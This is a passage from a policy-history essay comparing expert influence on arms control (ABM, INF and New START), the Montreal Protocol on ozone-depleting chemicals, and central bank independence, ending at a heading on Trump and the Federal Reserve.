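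Congress also appointed a commission, led by Donald Rumsfeld, to assess the missile threat. In July 1998 it concluded that within about five years of deciding to do so, a country such as North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. Richard Garwin, one of the commissioners, had argued publicly against Sentinel thirty years earlier. He agreed with the commission about the threat but still thought the proposed defence would not work. Politicians made far more use of his opinion on the threat than his opinion on the defence, and in March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as it was technically possible. Rumsfeld became defence secretary in 2001.

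The new system soon had a constituency. The first interceptors arrived in Alaska in 2004, and the programme brought contracts to large companies and jobs to several states. The ABM Treaty had saved the government money, but no company or district depended on it for income.

### Russian violations and China's build-up

American officials offer another explanation, in which the experts' weakness hardly matters. They say that Russia broke the agreements, that China never joined them, and that no president would have kept limits that applied only to the United States. "A bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026," DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva, according to RFE/RL.

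This is most convincing for the INF Treaty. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, and NATO governments came to agree that Russia had broken the treaty. China, which was not a member, had built many missiles of the kind the United States had given up. Still, Obama kept the United States in the treaty after finding the violation. Russia had also restricted some flights under the Open Skies Treaty, but the European members, who had the same complaint, stayed in when the United States left.

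The explanation does not fit the ABM Treaty. Bush did not accuse Russia of violating it, Russia wanted to keep it, and China then had only about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland. The explanation does not fit the test ban either, because the ban had not yet come into force, although senators did worry that other countries might cheat.

New START is harder to judge. Russia stopped inspections and notifications during its war in Ukraine (CBS News, *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*), but in September 2025 Putin offered to respect the central limits for another year. Trump told an interviewer in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires," which the Arms Control Association took as a sign that he would let the treaty lapse (*Trump on New START*, 2026). On the day it expired, he called for a new and better treaty. A stronger arms control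 network might have persuaded him to accept Putin's offer, which required no Senate vote. It would probably not have secured a new treaty, because 67 senators would have had to accept limits shared with Russia, which had stopped inspections, while China remained free to expand its arsenal.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme

Another expert initiative fared better. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, a Harvard group that included Ashton Carter warned that Soviet nuclear weapons might end up in the wrong hands. Carter and other specialists briefed Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Within weeks, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons. No mass movement backed the plan, and many voters disliked the idea of sending money to Moscow.

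The Nunn–Lugar programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Unlike a treaty, it depended on new money every year, but that money paid American contractors and kept Pentagon officials working on it. Legislators could also count the missiles it had destroyed. House Republicans tried to cut the programme in the mid-1990s, but it survived.

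The programme's work in Russia lasted about two decades. In 2012 the Russian government, which by then had more money and was less willing to accept American inspectors, said it would not renew the agreement in its existing form. A narrower arrangement followed in 2013, and most of the remaining cooperation stopped by the end of 2014. The programme's American supporters could protect its budget but had no influence over whether Russia consented to it.

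### The position in late 2026

Nobody has shown that the United States or Russia has exceeded New START's limits since the treaty expired. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in August that no public data showed the United States above the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, though he saw many signs that it was preparing to deploy more. The article, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), says Russia has promised to stay within the limits as long as the United States does.

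Some published estimates that look like evidence of a breach count more weapons than the treaty did. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026 and the United States about 1,770. The institute includes weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Its estimate for the United States was about as high in 2022, when the official count under the treaty was 1,420. Without inspections, outsiders cannot determine whether either country breached the treaty.

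It is also unclear whether the two governments ever had an informal understanding. In a February podcast, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a report that American and Russian envoys had agreed to respect New START's limits for six months while they talked, and pointed out that such a deal would have no verification and no agreed definitions. In August, a source in the Russian foreign ministry told Kommersant that the two sides had no contacts on the subject.

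On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations, with or without China, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

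The same three countries had already endorsed the declaration about nuclear war, along with Britain and France, in January 2022. China's position changed in one small way. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. China has more than 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

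A Pentagon review may reduce the pressure for a larger American arsenal. The review, which officials previewed in August, would put less weight on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). That requirement has been one of the main reasons for building more strategic weapons, and some in Congress want to expand the force immediately. But the review would also give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role, so it is hardly a victory for the arms control experts.

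Some of those experts now propose less demanding agreements. Michael Albertson's *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (2026) argues for a treaty with Russia based on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that the United States, Russia and China each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures, in September 2022, and Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it has loaded every silo. None of the three would have to dismantle anything, and they could do most of the counting by satellite. Lewis concedes that the promise would not limit warheads and that the old counting rules suit China's forces badly. The promise would not need the Senate's consent, but any of the three presidents could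 abandon it without notice.

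## Scientists and the treaty on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which lies high in the atmosphere and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments have tightened the treaty repeatedly, and none of its 198 parties has left it, whereas most of the nuclear arms treaties have ended. Haas wrote his own case study in the 1992 special issue about the Montreal Protocol. In one respect it is a harder test of expert influence than the ABM Treaty, because a large industry made the chemicals and at first fought to keep selling them.

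### Spray cans and the first ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and by the 1970s companies used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

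- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

American consumers responded before their government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large household products company, announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this put at risk as much as a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and a federal ban followed in 1978. Nobody had to organize a mass movement for this, partly because shoppers could easily switch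 to pumps and roll-ons. But millions of people took part, so scientists and officials did not achieve the first restrictions alone.

Public interest faded once spray cans containing CFCs were gone. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits on CFCs to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that the chemicals would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer. The academy lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4% in reports published in 1982 and 1983. By publishing the lower estimates, the scientists weakened their own case, as Haas's test of anomalous evidence requires, and the EPA's proposal stalled.

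### From the ozone hole to Montreal

In 1985 British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted anything like it. Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that satellites had missed the loss because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. During the treaty talks, most scientists still thought the ozone hole might have a natural cause. They later found that reactions on icy clouds in the polar winter turn chlorine into forms that quickly destroy ozone.

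Governments had agreed in March 1985 to cooperate on research but not to limit CFCs. Each side wanted the other to adopt the policy that would cost its own side least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFC sprays, which most of them had already restricted. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, as it had already done at home, where its factories had enough spare capacity to keep increasing output under the cap.

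Detailed negotiations began in December 1986. The American delegation sought an eventual cut of up to 95%, while the Europeans at first offered little more than a freeze. The treaty signed in Montreal in September 1987 required industrialized countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

Halving CFC production was a political compromise, and it would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. EPA officials had said that would take a cut of 85%. CFCs last so long that the atmosphere was removing only about 15 tonnes for every 100 that people released, so after a 50% cut people would still have been adding 50 tonnes for every 15 or so removed.

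### Haas's explanation and its critics

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argued that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced the timing and strictness of the controls. He drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Members of the community gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Haas argued that by winning over the United States and DuPont, the community changed the circumstances in which every other government and company had to decide.

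The network was small. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a teaching diagram of Haas's account, names only 14 people, along with unnamed EPA officials. The 14 include Molina and Rowland, the NASA scientist Robert Watson, EPA administrator Lee Thomas, UNEP director Mostafa Tolba, and Benedick. The officials among them could put the scientists' conclusions directly into American proposals and UN drafts. But including them makes the theory harder to test, because a network that contains the chief negotiator is almost certain to have influenced the negotiations. Benedick's membership also means that his praise for the scientists is partly praise for his own side.

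In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin disputed the role of scientific consensus. She argued that the facts accepted in 1987 were compatible with anything from a freeze to a phase-out, so the outcome depended on how people framed them. EPA staff acted as what she called knowledge brokers, who translated the research for politicians and chose what to emphasize. They drew attention to the chlorine that would build up over many decades and the skin cancers that would follow. The negotiators had agreed to leave the unexplained ozone hole out of their calculations, but Litfin thought it still made precaution seem more reasonable.

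Benedick's own testimony supports much of this. He concedes that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss outside the polar regions, and that the models' results changed each time scientists refined them. The projected harm to health also depended on how fast emissions were assumed to grow. A source that Haas cites found that it was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%.

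Litfin's argument narrows Haas's claim. A major international assessment led by NASA had involved about 150 scientists, and by 1986 even DuPont accepted that unlimited growth in CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The experts agreed about the mechanism and the direction of the danger but not about how large the cuts should be, so the officials in the network had to come up with a figure.

Another explanation is American self-interest. Sunstein points to EPA estimates that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would have cost the same and brought benefits worth $1,363 billion. Given those figures, any government that cared about its citizens would have acted. But the EPA's staff belonged to the network and its estimates rested on the scientists' projections, so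 without the experts nobody would have known that the country had this interest.

### The fight inside the Reagan administration

President Reagan had come to office promising less regulation, and during the talks in the spring of 1987 several of his officials tried to weaken the American position. They included Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and people in the White House science and budget offices. According to Benedick, they belittled the science, tried to have him dismissed, and claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses.

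Newspapers ridiculed the suggestion, and the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek strong controls. The president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the benefits of controls would far exceed the costs. Reagan then sided with Thomas and Secretary of State George Shultz, and the Senate approved the finished treaty unanimously in March 1988.

The experts already held important posts, but they might have lost this dispute without help from Congress and the press. Congress had also given them legal support through the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required the EPA to act against any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the agency under the act and obtained a deadline of late 1987 for a decision. Even if officials blocked the treaty,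 therefore, the EPA might still regulate CFCs at home.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont and other producers spent the 1970s disputing the science and warning of job losses, although DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat. DuPont's scientists had found possible substitutes by the end of the decade. These cost more, and customers would not buy them while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s.

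By then CFCs had become a poor business. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that the collapse of aerosol sales left American factories with too much capacity, so real prices stayed flat for more than a decade. European companies could still sell CFCs for sprays and gained market share. Consumers who stopped buying aerosols in 1975 had therefore made further regulation less costly for American industry and given it a reason to want the same rules for its rivals.

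In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the standard models with the company's own production forecasts. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and management accepted their recommendation to limit production. Steed also believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobbying group of about 500 producers and users, accepted international controls, and DuPont announced its own change of policy soon after.

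The company could expect to gain from the change. It thought substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. If it sold half as much at five times the price, its revenue would be two and a half times as large, though its costs would also rise. Refrigerator makers could tolerate the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of each machine. Only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by restricting the cheaper CFCs.

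These interests explain why American industry stopped resisting better than they explain what the treaty required. DuPont wanted a cap on production and a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it still denied that immediate cuts were necessary. A Greenpeace paper hostile to DuPont quotes the company making the same argument in a letter to senators in early March 1988. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The experts had changed the company's view of the facts, but its commercial position made the new facts much easier to accept.

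Europe's producers resisted for longer and had close ties to their governments. Benedick says his delegation came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. He also alleges that, for political reasons, the British government cut off money for the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole. American chemical companies paid instead, because they wanted the uncertainty resolved.

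### Expert panels, trade limits and the fund

The treaty was weak in 1987, but its negotiators had made it easy to strengthen. Members can vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the vote binds every member without new ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialized countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to the end of 1995. The list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

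New science was part of the reason. Chlorine had reached three parts per billion in the stratosphere, and the Antarctic hole had appeared after it passed two, so stabilizing chlorine at the higher level would have made the hole permanent. Governments also needed to know whether industry could do without CFCs, and the treaty had set up expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, has a similar role for artificial intelligence, though it is not attached to a treaty.

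Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panels were decisive in this later tightening. Many of their members were engineers from companies that used CFCs. They knew which uses their companies could give up, and they learned about alternatives from one another. Electronics companies, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or skip cleaning altogether, so they did not have to wait for DuPont's substitutes. As the panels reported that faster cuts were feasible, governments adopted those cuts, and the new deadlines led companies to find more alternatives.

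The panels' dependence on industry also gave companies influence over what governments thought possible. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls this technological power. Producers promoted HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs, which do not damage ozone but do warm the climate. Falkner finds that officials in North America and Europe largely ignored early warnings that both might need regulation later. He shows that national positions followed corporate strategies. DuPont invested in HCFCs, while Britain's ICI moved more decisively into HFCs, and in the early 1990s most European governments sought earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States did. Governments eventually restricted both groups of chemicals, so this was not full regulatory capture, but industry helped to decide the order and speed of the restrictions.

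The treaty also gave countries practical reasons to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer countries to trade with. A member can legally withdraw with a year's notice, much as it could from an arms treaty, but it would then face these restrictions.

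Poorer countries had caused little of the problem and expected to need more refrigerators. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that it was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund to pay those countries' additional costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund still depends on what donors will give every three years. The treaty's technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). allAfrica later reported that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 had agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money. This was down from a record $965 million for the previous three years (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge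 and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)), even though the treaty had kept all its members and its legal force.

### Illegal CFC-11 production in China

The treaty banned nearly all production of CFC-11, once common in foam and spray cans, worldwide from 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, which suggested that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

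The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of emissions a year, roughly half of the global increase, to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its monitoring, and two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that emissions had returned to about their earlier level by 2019.

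Scientists could detect the cheating without relying on China's reports, because CFC-11 mixes into air that other countries can sample. They could not locate all of it, since large parts of the world had no monitoring stations nearby. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, now also do not match atmospheric measurements.

### HFCs and changes of government in Washington

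In October 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali and agreed to cut HFCs by 80% or more by 2047. The Kigali Amendment could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The first Trump administration did not send it to the Senate, but in December 2020 Trump signed a spending bill that contained the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act. The act reduces the US supply of HFCs by 85% by 2036. In September 2022, under President Biden, the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

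That was two votes fewer than New START had received in 2010, although this treaty was about climate change, on which the parties were deeply divided. Support from American manufacturers was decisive. They had invested in the next generation of refrigerants and told senators that the amendment would help them export.

Trump's second administration has loosened the regulations under the AIM Act. The EPA published a final rule on 26 May 2026 that lets new supermarket refrigeration systems use refrigerants with a global warming potential of up to 1,400 until 2032, as National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) explains. A kilogram of refrigerant at that limit traps as much heat as 1,400 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The previous limit was 150 or 300, depending on the system. The EPA projects savings of $976 million, mostly for supermarkets,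 according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026).

Businesses were on both sides. Food retailers and semiconductor companies had asked for more time, but *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash from American manufacturers. Three associations of distributors and contractors sued. In a statement from HARDI (2026), the distributors' group, the associations argued that the rule would raise demand for HFCs while the law continued to cut the supply. They cited the EPA's own forecast that the rule would raise refrigerant prices by 12% to 24% by 2029. State attorneys general and the NRDC also sued, according to *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (Gray, 2026).

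The three associations give the policy a constituency that the ABM Treaty lacked, but they defend it only where it suits them. They welcomed another part of the same rule, which lets contractors keep installing existing stocks of home air conditioners that use an older refrigerant. The statute has protected the policy more firmly. The EPA could change the dates and limits it had set itself, but only Congress can repeal the overall reduction in supply. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's powers under the act (Kurt (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

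### The recovery of the ozone layer

The treaty has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports that the treaty's scientific panel projected in its 2022 assessment that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates assume that countries keep their current policies. The panel's next assessment is due in 2026.

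The Antarctic ozone hole still varies greatly with the weather. It was unusually small in 2025, but in September 2026 it reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade. NASA and NOAA attribute its size to a strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that keeps the air over Antarctica cold and isolated. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports a NASA scientist's estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

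## Economists and independent central banks

A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rates. It is independent if the government cannot dictate those rates or dismiss the bank's officials for disagreeing with it. Lower rates usually raise employment for a while and raise prices later, so a government facing an election has good reason to keep control of them. Yet at least 30 countries passed laws making their central banks more independent between 1990 and 1995, according to Sylvia Maxfield's *Gatekeepers of Growth* (1997). Voters disliked inflation, but no mass movement demanded these laws. Central banking therefore comes closer than arms control or ozone protection to a case of experts changing policy by themselves.

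### The inflation bias

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government free to choose the best policy each year can end up worse off than one bound by a rule, because people anticipate its choices. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983), Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument as it applies to inflation.

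Suppose that firms and workers agree on wages at the start of the year, according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. In the simplest version, each point of unexpected inflation adds one point to output. The policymaker dislikes inflation but wants output to be k points above its normal level, and so chooses inflation to minimize this loss:

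½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is the weight the policymaker puts on output. The policymaker takes expectations as given, because the wage agreements are already in force. Setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives:

π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

Let k be 4 and λ be 0.5. If the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it, its best choice is 1.33% inflation, so it breaks the promise. People who see this coming will expect 1.33%, but then the government's best choice is 1.78%. Expectations settle only where people expect what the government will choose. Putting πᵉ = π into the formula gives π = λk, or 2%.

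At that point everyone expects the inflation, so output stays at its normal level. The country has 2% inflation and gains nothing from it. The policymaker's loss is 6, but it would have been 4 under a binding commitment to zero inflation. Economists call this extra inflation the inflation bias.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy in which the government appoints a central banker who cares less about output than it does, and then doesn't interfere. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4% and average output is unchanged. The disadvantage appears when a shock hits the economy. Suppose a rise in oil prices would cut output by 3 points if the central bank did nothing.

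| Weight on output (λ) | Normal inflation | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 2 points below normal |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.7 points below normal |

Rogoff therefore wanted a central banker who was stricter about inflation than the public but also cared about unemployment. Politicians could still find the proposal attractive because it offered lower inflation without permanently higher unemployment.

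Some economists doubted that the model described real central banks. Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) from 1994 to 1996, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he and his colleagues had not been trying to push output above its normal level. If k is zero, so is the bias, whatever the value of λ. But politicians may still want k to be above zero, and Blinder's colleagues could ignore them partly because the Fed was already independent.

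Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that appointing a strict banker only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break its promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its promise to leave the banker alone. The model explains why a government might want to commit itself, but not what would stop it from reversing that commitment later.

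### Independence and low inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers supplied the best-known evidence in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, using scores for each central bank's independence. Inflation averaged 3.0% in Germany and 3.2% in Switzerland, which had the highest scores, and 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had the lowest. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. These findings matched the model's predictions and were simple enough for a finance minister to grasp from a single chart.

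But 16 countries is a small sample, and they differed in many other ways. Many Germans remembered that hyperinflation had wiped out savings in 1923. A public that hates inflation may demand both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the bank's independence may not be what keeps inflation low. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared 62 countries in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). Once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade and political stability, central bank independence explained very little of the difference in inflation.

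In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. Frequent turnover may be a sign that the government ignores the law, although high inflation can also get a governor fired.

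Later research has been more favorable to the laws. In *More Effective than We Thought*, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. Overall, the evidence supports a modest effect that depends on whether governments respect the law. The evidence was even weaker when most governments adopted these laws, so economists were more confident than their data justified.

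### New Zealand, Britain and the post-communist countries

New Zealand acted first. Its inflation had exceeded 10% for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and a Labour government was already reorganizing the state on the advice of Treasury economists. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act of 1989 made price stability the central bank's main objective. The finance minister and the governor had to sign a public agreement on an inflation target, and the minister could seek the governor's dismissal for missing it. The first target, 0–2%, owed less to theory than to a similar figure that Roger Douglas, then finance minister, had mentioned in a 1988 television interview.

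Both main parties supported the act, and inflation fell to about 2% by the end of 1991. Inflation was also falling in most other rich countries, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the act. Later governments changed the bank's instructions without taking back control of interest rates. A Labour-led government added employment to the bank's objectives in 2018, and a National-led government removed it in 2023.

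In Britain, two Conservative chancellors, Nigel Lawson and Norman Lamont, had privately urged independence for the Bank of England, but their prime ministers refused. Five days after Labour won the election of 1 May 1997, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank would set interest rates. His adviser Ed Balls, who had studied economics at Harvard, had argued for independence in a 1992 pamphlet. Labour had not campaigned on the plan, and most voters first heard of it from Brown's announcement.

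Michael King's *Epistemic Communities and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2005) credits a community of monetary economists with bringing the idea of central bank independence to British politicians. But the economists had also persuaded the two Conservative chancellors, so their arguments alone cannot explain why Britain adopted it in 1997. Labour had a reason to act that the Conservatives lacked, because investors remembered the inflation and currency crises of earlier Labour governments. A new chancellor could reassure them by giving up control of interest rates, which they feared he would misuse.

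The Bank of England Act of 1998 put the change into law. It left the choice of target to the government and let the Treasury overrule the Bank in an extreme emergency. The Conservatives opposed the reform but accepted it in 2000, and no later government has reversed it.

The post-communist countries had to build modern central banks almost from nothing. Juliet Johnson's *Priests of Prosperity* (2016), based on more than 160 interviews, describes how Western central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) trained the new banks' staff. Officials from Prague or Bishkek attended courses in London and Vienna, and came back with the same models and the same belief in central bank independence. They had joined an international profession whose members also met in Basel, where central bankers helped write the rules on bank capital.

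This closely resembles how Haas expected expert ideas to spread, but governments had other reasons to agree. Countries that wanted to join the European Union had to make their central banks independent. Russia and Kyrgyzstan passed similar laws without being candidates, but both were borrowing from the IMF.

Johnson also found that the new central bankers often had more in common with their foreign colleagues than with politicians and voters at home. They therefore had few domestic allies when the financial crisis of 2008 damaged the profession's reputation. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán clashed with the central bank for several years and in 2013 made his economy minister its governor.

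### Posen's argument about the banks

While the laws were still spreading, the American economist Adam Posen offered an explanation for this weakness. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argued that independence lasts and keeps inflation low only where a powerful group wants low inflation and will defend the central bank. He thought the financial sector was the most likely defender.

Banks often lend at fixed rates, so unexpected inflation costs them money. Suppose a bank lends $100 for a year at 5%, expecting 2% inflation and so a real gain of about 3%. If inflation turns out to be 7%, the $105 it gets back buys about 2% less than the original $100 did. Other businesses may prefer cheap credit and a weaker currency, and they also lobby the government.

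Posen scored countries on features of their banking and political systems that he expected to make banks more hostile to inflation and more effective in opposing it. Countries with higher scores had more independent central banks and lower inflation. When he took these scores into account, legal independence no longer had a significant effect on inflation. He thought the law mostly reflected how strong the central bank's supporters were.

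His measure was indirect. It included, for example, whether a country was federal, which could affect inflation for reasons unrelated to banks. Britain also fits the theory poorly, since London had a powerful financial sector throughout the high inflation of the 1970s. But Posen answers McCallum's question about what prevents a government from changing its mind. His argument also implies that a country could copy New Zealand's law and get little benefit if nobody there would object when the government broke it.

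### Populist governments and Turkey

Populist leaders claim to represent the true people against a corrupt elite, which makes unelected central bankers an obvious target. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900. Fifteen years after a populist took office, income per person was about 10% lower than in comparable countries without one. Populists often take power when an economy is already in trouble, and the comparison can only partly correct for this.

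Michael Gavin and Mark Manger's *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (2023) examines how populist leaders treat central banks. They used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analysts' reports on emerging economies. Populists put public pressure on central banks more often than other leaders did, unless financial markets restrained them, and more often got the interest rates they wanted. Populists could usually do this without changing the law. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) covers 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018 and finds that even those with strong legal protection came under pressure, nearly always to lower rates.

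Turkey is the most extreme recent case. Its parliament made the central bank independent in 2001, during a financial crisis and with IMF support, and inflation fell below 10% by 2004. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. Under the presidential system that took effect in 2018, he could appoint and dismiss the bank's governors by decree.

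Erdoğan dismissed central bank governor Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, after Çetinkaya refused to cut rates. He dismissed the next governor, Murat Uysal, in November 2020. Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main rate to 19% in March 2021 and lost his job two days later. The governor who replaced Ağbal began cutting rates in September, although inflation was almost 20%. The lira lost more than 40% of its value against the dollar in 2021, and official inflation reached 85.5% in October 2022.

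The pandemic and the war in Ukraine were pushing prices up quickly in many countries by then. But inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6% in the same month, so world prices explain only a small part of Turkey's inflation. In December 2021, Turkey's main big-business association, TÜSİAD, called for a return to conventional policy, and Erdoğan rebuked it. Exporters and builders had more to gain from cheap credit.

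As the lira fell, investors made the policy very expensive for Turkey, but for almost two years they could not make its president abandon it. He allowed a return to orthodox policy only after winning re-election in May 2023. The central bank then raised its main rate from 8.5% to 50% within ten months. Inflation was still about 31% at the end of 2025.

### Trump's campaign against the Federal Reserve

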